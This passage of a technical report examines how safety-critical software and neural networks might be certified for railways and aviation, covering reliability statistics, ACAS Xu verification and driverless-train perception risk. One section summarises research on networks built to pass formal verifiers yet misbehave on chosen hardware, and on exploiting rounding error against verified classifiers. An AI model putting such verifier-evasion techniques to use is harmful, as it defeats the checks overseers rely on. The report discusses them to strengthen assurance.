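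Lower reliability targets are practical to demonstrate. The software that can shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, according to Thomas, and 4,600 successful demands are enough to show with 99 per cent confidence that it meets that target.

### Finding and fixing faults

Test teams normally repair a fault when they find it, and statisticians have models that project the resulting improvement. Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to six programs from an earlier experiment. In the first program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. A flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet their target. If the trend continued, reaching that level would take 23 repairs, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000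 years of running to appear. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and the remaining faults cause failures rarely and take longer to find. In tests of one command-and-control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

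### Why separately written programs fail together

Running two copies of one program offers no protection against its errors. An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs from the same specification and let the computers vote. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions, each wrong on one input in a million and each running once a second. The system fails when at least two are wrong together. If the versions fail independently, that happens at a rate of

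3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which is close to SIL 4. Without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures in the 1980s with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result.

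Different versions of a program can fail together because their programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe a second cause that would remain even without those similar mistakes, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. But because all the failures fall among the hard inputs, the two fail together on 1 per cent × 1/10 × 1/10, or one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. AI systems that combine several ways of detecting an obstacle have the same problem in fog or darkness.

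A long test may not reveal that versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If single versions fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, independence implies a joint failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Butler and Finelli point out that if the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a tester could run the system for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure. Littlewood and Strigini accept that separate versions improve reliability, though by much less than independence would imply. Nobody can measure the improvement at the reliability levels an airliner requires.

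### What an update does to the evidence

The formula for T holds only if conditions during the test match those in use, because a program's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives. The system must also stay the same during and after the test. Thomas adds that someone must detect and record every dangerous failure, which is doubtful on a railway where wrong-side failures can go unreported.

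Changing an aircraft's software can introduce new risks, as happened recently with the A320. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 pitched suddenly, injuring 22 people, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day and has since attributed the weakness to a software update in one of the onboard computers. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025), in the worst case the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, could have moved without a command and overstressed the aircraft.

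Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory whatever software is running. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor suggested that a condition in the new program might be more sensitive to a flipped bit than anything in earlier versions. If so, engineers could not have learned about that sensitivity from the hours flown with those versions.

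About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of that size flies 18 million hours a year. With unchanged software and no dangerous failures, it would take the fleet 20 months to demonstrate a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, 17 years to demonstrate 10⁻⁸, and about 166 years to demonstrate 10⁻⁹.

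Thomas would disregard all evidence from before a change unless someone can prove that the change cannot affect the failure rate. This rule is strict, but Littlewood and Strigini give a good reason for it, which is that a bad repair can make a program worse without limit. Railway engineers who retest only part of an interlocking after a change rely on an argument that the change does not affect the rest.

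That argument is much harder to make for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. Retraining can alter parameters throughout the network, and Wiesbrock (2026) notes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that nobody knows what the individual parameters mean. Engineers therefore have no separate part that they can show to be unaffected. If 1,000 units received a retrained network every month, each version would accumulate about 730,000 hours of operation, enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and reach SIL 1. With yearly retraining it would reach SIL 2. SIL 3 would require leaving the network unchanged for more than three years, although new attacks may require much faster updates.

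### Starting with some confidence

Bayesian statistics offers a way to use evidence from before the test. It treats probability as a degree of belief, which each observation then revises. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an assessor who begins with no view of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without failure, this assessor's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

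A program that has run perfectly for a year therefore has an even chance of failing during the next year.

An assessor with relevant experience can start with more confidence in the system. In a simple version of their model, this prior belief counts as b hours of failure-free running. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the system has an even chance of running for another b + t₀ hours without failure. To reach a million hours with a 1,000-hour test, the assessor must start with b at 999,000, so almost all the final confidence comes from the prior belief.

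The obvious source for such a belief is the development process. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and the assessor has no other information about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent. But a project counts as a success only if its product achieved the required failure rate, and nobody has measured that for the strictest targets. Thomas mentions an evaluation of aviation software that found no discernible difference in defects between programs developed to the strictest level and those developed to lower levels.

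The accident record is better evidence for established methods. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements. The mistakes were in the requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. This record justifies some confidence in the next conventional flight-control program, but it is not evidence about neural networks, which engineers develop and check differently.

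More recent work asks for less from the assessor. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, and the mathematics assumes the least favourable case consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system fails no more often than 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and has no other opinion. In the least favourable case, there is a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is just above the 10⁻⁸ limit for SIL 4. After T hours without failure, the odds that the system meets the limit have risen from 9 to 1 to

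9 × e^((10⁻⁸ − 10⁻¹⁰) × T) to 1.

For 95 per cent confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 75 million hours. That is a quarter of the 300 million hours in the table, and 1,000 units would accumulate them in 8.6 years. The saving depends entirely on the assessor's initial 90 per cent confidence, since an assessor who started at 95 per cent would not have needed a test.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend the method to a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and many logs record that it failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad show that even a cautious interpretation of such logs can give dangerously optimistic results. Detailed logs also leave some outcomes uncertain. If the car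 brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what, if anything, it would have hit otherwise. The same uncertainty would arise whenever an AI stopped or diverted a train.

They also summarise work on two related problems. Some evidence can carry over to a new version if the assessor has grounds to believe the change was an improvement. In "confidence bootstrapping", a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates, which limits the harm if its initial confidence was misplaced.

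### Testing AI by sampling

For AI, the requirement that test conditions match use affects every choice of test case. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a system that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, 86 per cent with the proportions reversed, and 90.7 per cent at the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany.

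Wiesbrock therefore argues that tests must include situations in proportion to how often they occur in the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. A test set that covers many combinations is not enough. The proposed method adds probabilities to a structured description of the domain, so that a computer can draw representative cases and calculate how many it needs. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation, with weather, track, level crossings and signals. The results depend on those probabilities, which are least certain for rare events, and these matter most for safety.

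He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose proving that the overall risk from a robot or self-driving car is below a stated threshold, instead of trying to prove that it is safe in every situation. They warn that simulation alone can underestimate the risk, because the simulated machine and its surroundings do not quite match reality. The paper sets out a research programme, not a finished method, and does not cover deliberate attacks.

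### Structured arguments and guards

Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on the argument that connects the evidence to the claim of safety. Their method, Assurance 2.0, is a stricter form of safety case. The main claim must follow logically from smaller claims, each with its own evidence, and reviewers record specific doubts, called defeaters. The developers must answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Reviewers also ask whether the evidence would look the same if the system were unsafe. When the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a year without failure is weak evidence, because a system a thousand times worse would probably also run for a year without failing.

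This approach can expose a weak argument, but it cannot supply missing evidence. Assurance for conventional software depends on knowing how the program works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Engineers can only test from the outside, using methods such as random inputs and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which gives "very low confidence". Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a simpler, thoroughly verified component that checks the AI's outputs as it runs. A second, different AI would probably make the system safer too, but assessors could not say by how much.

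### Which SILs are within reach

With 1,000 identical units and no changes, operating experience alone could support SIL 1 in 12 days, SIL 2 in four months, SIL 3 in 3.4 years and SIL 4 in decades. An assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the system was a hundred times better than the limit for the level in question would need only about ten months for SIL 3 and 8.6 years for SIL 4.

Thomas thinks that nobody can demonstrate even SIL 1 in this way, but the 300,000 hours needed is a modest total for a fleet. Thomas's objection is stronger when it concerns the conditions, which railways would find hard to meet. Every junction has its own layout and traffic, so 1,000 interlockings are not identical systems in identical environments. Collecting the hours with the AI in command would also expose passengers to the risk under test. If the AI instead only recorded the commands it would have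 given, engineers would have to work out what those commands would have caused.

The calculation would be different for an AI that took command only during cyberattacks. If an attack came once a year, a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour would allow about one in 11,000 attacks to end in a dangerous response. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the AI meets this limit would take about 34,000 simulated attacks without a dangerous response, which is feasible. However, the simulated attacks would have to be representative of real ones, and a real attacker can choose a method the testers left out. The tests would also have to cover the risk, present every hour, that the AI takes command when there is no attack.

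Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that it does not need software this reliable. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a reactor needs better protection than that, the rest has to come from separate equipment.

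## A collision-avoidance neural network small enough to verify

Researchers have applied formal proof, which does not depend on long test runs, to some neural networks. The standard example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. It is close to the best case for certifying AI by proof, because its networks are tiny and engineers already had a table of the advice the networks were supposed to give.

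### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe an early prototype with seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
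- the previous advisory

The system issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees a second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees a second.

The designers had calculated the advisories in advance, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, and stored them in a table. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it using less than 3 megabytes. They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and gives every advisory a score. The system then issues the advisory with the lowest score.

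A network has 300 units in six layers of 50. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before it by fixed weights and adds a constant. It passes the result on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

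### One property as a formula

One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. They first had to define "close" and "directly ahead" exactly. Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the intruder's direction and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and v_own and v_int the two speeds in feet per second. For every combination of inputs,

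if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then min(weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) < clear of conflict,

where the second line compares the scores of the advisories. The intruder is about 460 to 550 metres away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, and both aircraft are travelling at more than 1,000 kilometres an hour. In every such situation, at least one turn must score better than keeping course.

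### How Reluplex searches

Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that meets the conditions but for which the network gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If the search shows that none exists, the property holds.

Verification would be easy without the ReLUs. The rest of the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, and a standard technique, the simplex method, quickly finds whether a set of such linear conditions has a solution. Each ReLU is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. Once the solver knows which, the ReLU is linear too. A solver could therefore try every pattern of on and off, but 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

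Reluplex postpones deciding whether each ReLU is on or off. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent. Once it finds values that satisfy the linear conditions, it corrects the inconsistent ReLUs one at a time, adjusting the other variables as needed. If it has corrected the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU on and one with it off.

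Fixing one unit often settles others. In a small network adapted from the paper, the input x lies between −2 and 2, the two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Suppose the solver has to prove that the output never exceeds 2. The two units have four on-off patterns, but two cases are enough:

1. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0. The second unit then gives zero and the output is x, which is at most 2.
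2. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0. The output is then −x, which is also at most 2.

In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the rest.

### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

The head-on property held for all 42 networks Katz and colleagues tested it on. The proofs needed 52,080 splits in total, or about 1,240 per network. The table omits three of the ten properties they tested. Each of those three concerned a single network, and Reluplex proved them all.

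| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
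| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The 35 failures of one property turned out to be acceptable because the engineers' expectation was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" a bad score even when the intruder is far away. The last failure listed was a real error. The network disagreed with the original table on one input, and the researchers planned to correct this by retraining.

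Verifiers have become much faster since then. ACAS Xu is now a routine benchmark in an annual contest for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a time limit of 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem. Some of these problems originally took days to solve.

### One advisory and a whole encounter

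Even a valid proof of the head-on property does little to show that the network prevents collisions. Under the formula's conditions, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are less than a second apart. A strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so if both are at the same height, the correct advisory comes too late.

Avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed complete encounters under the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

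Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of cases. They then started from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and worked backwards one second at a time. If a chain of advisories led back to a point where the intruder was still out of range, more than 18 kilometres away, the system had allowed a near-collision.

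The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that ended in a near-collision, and these encounters still did when Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding. In some, the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system commanded a turn back into the intruder's path.

Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the system. A batch contained 17 near-collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same height, but only about one batch in 14 contained any when the vertical gap was closing.

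The same method also proved that the version with rounded inputs was safe when the aircraft's own speed was at least 1,000 feet per second. Checking all 3.7 million cases took 32 minutes. The method only requires running the networks, so it would work on a network of any size with few enough inputs. An engineer could therefore build the rounding into the product and certify what amounts to a very large table. But the proof covers only that version at those speeds, and it still assumes that the intruder never turns.

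### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic and so could not fully guarantee its results.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. They worked with image classifiers and a verifier that checks whether small changes to a picture can alter its label. They adjusted a picture's brightness until the verifier could only just prove the label safe, found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and then added tiny random variations until rounding error altered it. The running network mislabelled pictures whose labels the verifier had proved safe.

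Accidental errors of this kind occur only where the proof has almost no margin, so engineers could reduce the risk by demanding a larger one. Sabotage is harder to guard against. The order of additions can change a rounded result. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use such differences to detect which computer they are running on. The networks behave correctly in the verifier's exact model but misbehave on the chosen hardware, and every verifier tested gave wrong results for them. A railway that accepted a network from an untrusted supplier would therefore need a proof about the exact hardware and software in use. Such a proof is easier for arithmetic with a fixed number of decimal or binary places, because its rounding error has a known limit.

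### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, as did the largest in the previous year's contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 network classifies images, and the tools had to prove only that limited changes to particular pictures would not alter the label. The contest can also include networks for which the tools cannot solve every problem. On six much smaller image classifiers, the leading tool failed to settle 5 per cent of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

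Language models use a design called a transformer, which is harder to verify because it combines more kinds of non-linear calculation. The competition's benchmark for image-classifying transformers uses models deliberately shrunk to at most 76,000 parameters. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion.

| Network | Parameters | Size relative to one ACAS Xu network |
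|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 1 |
| Larger transformer in the image benchmark | 76,000 | 6 |
| Largest network in the 2026 competition | 138 million | about 10,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | about 75 million |

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) also states that existing verifiers can handle only models far smaller than any modern foundation model (a large general-purpose model). It proposes attaching a small, verifiable module to a large model that engineers cannot verify.

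A language model's inputs are as much of a problem for verification as its size. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, each within a known range. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens, more than the number of on-off patterns in an ACAS Xu network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only observes a model's answers may have to try every possible text, unless a formal rule describes the permitted inputs. Image verifiers avoid this by checking small changes to one picture, but *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that text has no equally convenient set of similar inputs.

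Researchers have verified small pieces of behaviour. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof at the scale of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The proof covers how a specially constructed version of the model closes quotation marks on a specified set of inputs.

Better tools and more computing power could make it possible to verify much larger networks. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was a tool that two researchers had built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant.

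### The missing specification

Even a powerful verifier needs someone to give it a property to prove. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper with contributors from Airbus, the French railway SNCF and Thales, lists specifying a learned system and verifying it as separate challenges. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) explains that developers of conventional software write the rules that govern its behaviour, whereas machine learning derives the rules from examples. A learned system can therefore behave exactly as trained and still not do what its developers intended.

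This was largely not a problem for ACAS Xu, because it had five possible advisories and engineers could check its answers against the table. They recognised one of the failures as an error this way. Even so, one of the ten properties they wrote was wrong for 35 networks, and the full set did not rule out collisions.

Few learned systems start from such a table. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if people could write the full specification, they would probably not need a neural network. A general AI agent defending a railway against a cyberattack might read fault logs, network traffic and messages from staff, and respond with commands, new code or instructions to drivers. Nobody can list all the situations it might face, so no table lists the right response to each one.

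But a complete specification may not be necessary. Railway engineers could require an AI to obey the invariants they already prove for interlockings, such as "points do not move under a train". If the AI's only outputs were commands to points and signals, a sufficiently powerful verifier could in principle check every command against those rules.

But the proof would still depend on accurate inputs, as it does for an interlocking, and an attacker could make an occupied track section appear clear. The rules also cover only what must never happen. An AI that kept every train stopped indefinitely would satisfy them all, even with one train standing in a smoke-filled tunnel. To prove that the AI chooses well in that situation, engineers would first have to decide how much collision risk to accept to get the train out. The designers of ACAS Xu settled a similar trade-off, between collisions and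 unnecessary alerts, before they calculated the table.

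## Driverless trains that confine AI to perception

Nobody can specify mathematically what a person on a railway track looks like, so engineers cannot prove that a neural network will always recognise one. Driverless metros mostly avoid the problem by running in tunnels or behind barriers, where obstacles are rare enough to neglect. On an ordinary railway, people, animals and vehicles can get onto the track, and a driverless train needs another way to detect them. European engineers have therefore designed trains in which AI at most detects what is ahead, and conventional software determines how the train responds.

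### A conventional program in charge of the brakes

*Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, 2022) proposes a driverless train for existing railway lines. The interlocking works as it does today, and the train receives a movement authority by radio. A program on the train, called the kernel, compares the train's position and speed with that authority and commands the brakes. Engineers can specify everything the kernel does, so a supplier could certify it under the same European standards as today's train protection equipment.

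Four perception modules give the kernel the information that a driver would otherwise gather by eye:

- Obstacle detection reports whether something is on the track and how far away it is.
- Signal classification reads trackside signals on lines where no equipment transmits them to the train.
- Refined positioning recognises landmarks, for example to stop the train at the right place in a station.
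- Passenger transfer supervision checks whether anyone is in the doorways or too close to the train.

A fifth module would have replaced the driver's sense that the train sounds or feels wrong. Haxthausen and colleagues left it out of their evaluation because it was unclear how well such a module would have to perform.

Each of the four modules has two channels with separate sensors. One channel uses either conventional image processing with hand-written rules or a simple device such as a light curtain across a door. The other uses a neural network. A small conventional program, the voter, compares their results. If both channels detect an obstacle but give different distances, the voter passes on the shorter one. If their results continue to differ on whether there is an obstacle, the voter reports a failure and the kernel makes an emergency stop. The voter reports that the doors are clear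 only when both channels detect nobody there.

An AI error can still kill someone in this design because the kernel acts on what the AI reports, even though the AI does not command the train directly. The interlocking keeps trains apart even when the AI is wrong, but no other equipment checks for a person on the track. On lines without electronic transmission of signals, the train could also pass a signal at danger if the AI mistook red for green.

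The perception modules also limit the train's speed, because they have to detect obstacles at least a braking distance ahead. A train that slows by one metre per second every second needs about 60 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour, 560 metres from 120 and 3.5 kilometres from 300. Haxthausen and colleagues found experimental evidence for obstacle detection only up to 120 kilometres an hour, so they restricted the design to freight trains, metros and trams.

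### A fixed list of responses to disruption

When something goes wrong on a conventional train, the driver works out what to do, following the rule book and instructions from the signaller. Haxthausen and colleagues gave this job to a disruption handler, a part of the kernel that holds a small library of responses. Engineers would fully specify each response and the conditions that trigger it before certification.

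For example, if a train overruns the end of its movement authority and the emergency brakes stop it, the handler contacts the radio block centre, obtains a safe destination and moves the train there. If the train detects an obstacle, the handler uses the normal brakes if they can stop the train in time and the emergency brakes otherwise. If the train's position is uncertain, the train slows down until it has a reliable reading, perhaps from a beacon on the track.

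If the train permanently loses a function it needs to drive itself, it stops and a person at a control centre drives it remotely. If remote control is unavailable, a driver must board the train or another locomotive must tow it. The train cannot drive itself again until someone resets the kernel.

Haxthausen and colleagues considered a more capable handler that would reason from general principles and priorities. They accepted that only such a handler could deal with unforeseen events, but rejected it for two reasons. The rules for handling trains in unusual situations are extremely extensive and differ between European countries, so checking that the handler had an adequate set would take tremendous effort. Proving that the handler always reached a decision in time would also be very hard. They preferred to expand the library of specified responses, even though people would have to rescue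 trains more often.

Designers of an AI that responds to cyberattacks face the same choice between a fixed list and an open-ended response. A neural network that composed its own response would be harder to check than the handler that Haxthausen and colleagues rejected, which would have followed rules that engineers could read.

They object mainly to the effort of checking, which better tools could reduce. They also assumed that a stopped train can wait for help, which is reasonable for a freight train in open country but less so for a crowded metro train in a tunnel.

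### What UL 4600 requires of the perception modules

The European railway standards offered no way to certify the neural networks in this design, so as a thought experiment, Haxthausen and colleagues assessed their train under the 2020 edition of UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole system, including functions based on machine learning, though its examples and checklists are mostly about cars.

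Only the software that interprets the sensor data needs the new standard, because the kernel, the voters and the sensors are conventional. The developers must define the operational design domain and the kinds of object the software has to distinguish, and then show that the test images cover them. The test images must be separate from the training images. The developers must also show that errors do not fall mainly on one group. For example, a module that recognised almost everyone on a platform but regularly missed people in wheelchairs would be unacceptable.

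A test should also count as a failure if the network gives the right answer for the wrong reason, such as classifying someone as a child because of a doll in their hand and not because of their size and face. Haxthausen and colleagues also advised against letting the networks learn in service, because it would be very difficult to show that learning could never make the train less safe. Engineers would instead retrain a network as a maintenance task and evaluate it again before use.

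They concluded that a train of this design could be certified for low-speed use. They thought a train that relied only on neural networks for perception could not be certified for this use and was also inadvisable. One reason is that railways have far fewer images for training and testing than the car industry. They did not calculate the remaining risk in their evaluation.

### The calculated chance of missing an obstacle

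Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, supplied that calculation for a low-speed freight train with no staff on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, on the grounds that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train doing so.

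The calculation has four steps.

1. Each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04. Gleirscher and colleagues judged from published results that neither kind of channel could yet achieve less than 0.02.
2. A module fails dangerously when both of its channels miss the obstacle. If they fail independently, the probability is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
3. The train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its sensor data, twice a day, or 2/24 times per hour. A single module therefore fails dangerously at a rate of (2/24) × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 1,300 times the limit.
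4. The train carries three modules and brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. If the modules also fail independently, the rate is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is about 290 times better than the limit.

The paper gives the single-module rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which does not match its inputs. Elsewhere it gives a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is consistent with 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The mismatch does not affect the final figure.

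From this result, Gleirscher and colleagues concluded that the obstacle detector could already be certified for slow freight trains, even with cameras as its only sensors. They added that EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, so the certification would have to use UL 4600.

The result depends little on how good each channel is, because almost all the safety comes from multiplying six probabilities together. If every channel missed one obstacle in ten, the rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still just inside the limit.

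The calculation leaves out false alarms, whose rates add across channels instead of multiplying. A false alarm in any of the six channels can stop the train, so if each produced one a day, the train could make six unnecessary stops a day.

### If the modules fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the modules fail independently, and experiments with separately written programs have shown how unsafe that assumption can be. Suppose that 1 per cent of module failures are shared, meaning that whatever defeats one module also defeats the other two. The shared failures alone then occur at a rate of

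(2/24) × 0.0016 × 0.01 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or 13 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the modules could share no more than about one failure in 1,300.

The result would be even worse if some obstacles were harder to detect than others. Suppose that a tenth of obstacles are hard to see, such as people in dark clothing at night, and that each channel misses 40 per cent of these and none of the others. Each channel still misses 4 per cent of obstacles overall, but the probability that all six miss an obstacle is now 0.1 × 0.4⁶, or about 0.0004, and the hazard rate is 340 times the limit.

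| Assumption | Dangerous misses per hour | Compared with the limit of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| One module, independent channels | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times too high |
| Three modules, all channels independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times better |
| As above, but each channel misses 10% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | just inside |
| Three modules, 1% of module failures shared | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times too high |
| Three modules, a tenth of obstacles hard to see | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 340 times too high |

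Gleirscher and colleagues proposed testing whether the two channels in a module are independent, rather than assuming it. A tool finds the pixels that led each channel to its answer, and a standard statistical check, the chi-squared test, looks for a relationship between the two sets. If it finds one, the developers retrain or redesign the network.

This test would catch two channels that work in the same way, but not necessarily two that work differently and both struggle in the dark. It also compares channels within a module, where shared misses matter less than they do between modules. If the two channels shared 1 per cent of their misses, the module's failure probability would rise only from 0.0016 to about 0.002. The paper assumes that the three modules fail independently because they would have different training and image recognition software.

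Engineers could instead measure joint failures directly. To stay within the limit at two encounters a day, all three modules can miss the same obstacle in no more than about 1.2 of every million encounters. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2.5 million obstacle images without a joint miss. A computer could process that many, but the images would have to be independent of each other and representative of what trains meet.

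Gleirscher and colleagues proposed a method for finding kinds of obstacle that a network cannot recognise. It is based on the coupon collector's problem of working out how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. They first divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into groups that it treats alike. Testers then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every group has appeared and a further, unrecognised kind of obstacle would very probably have appeared too. If that kind made up one image in 10,000, about 30,000 draws would give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The method cannot find a kind of obstacle that is missing from the database.

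### Checking the network's answer

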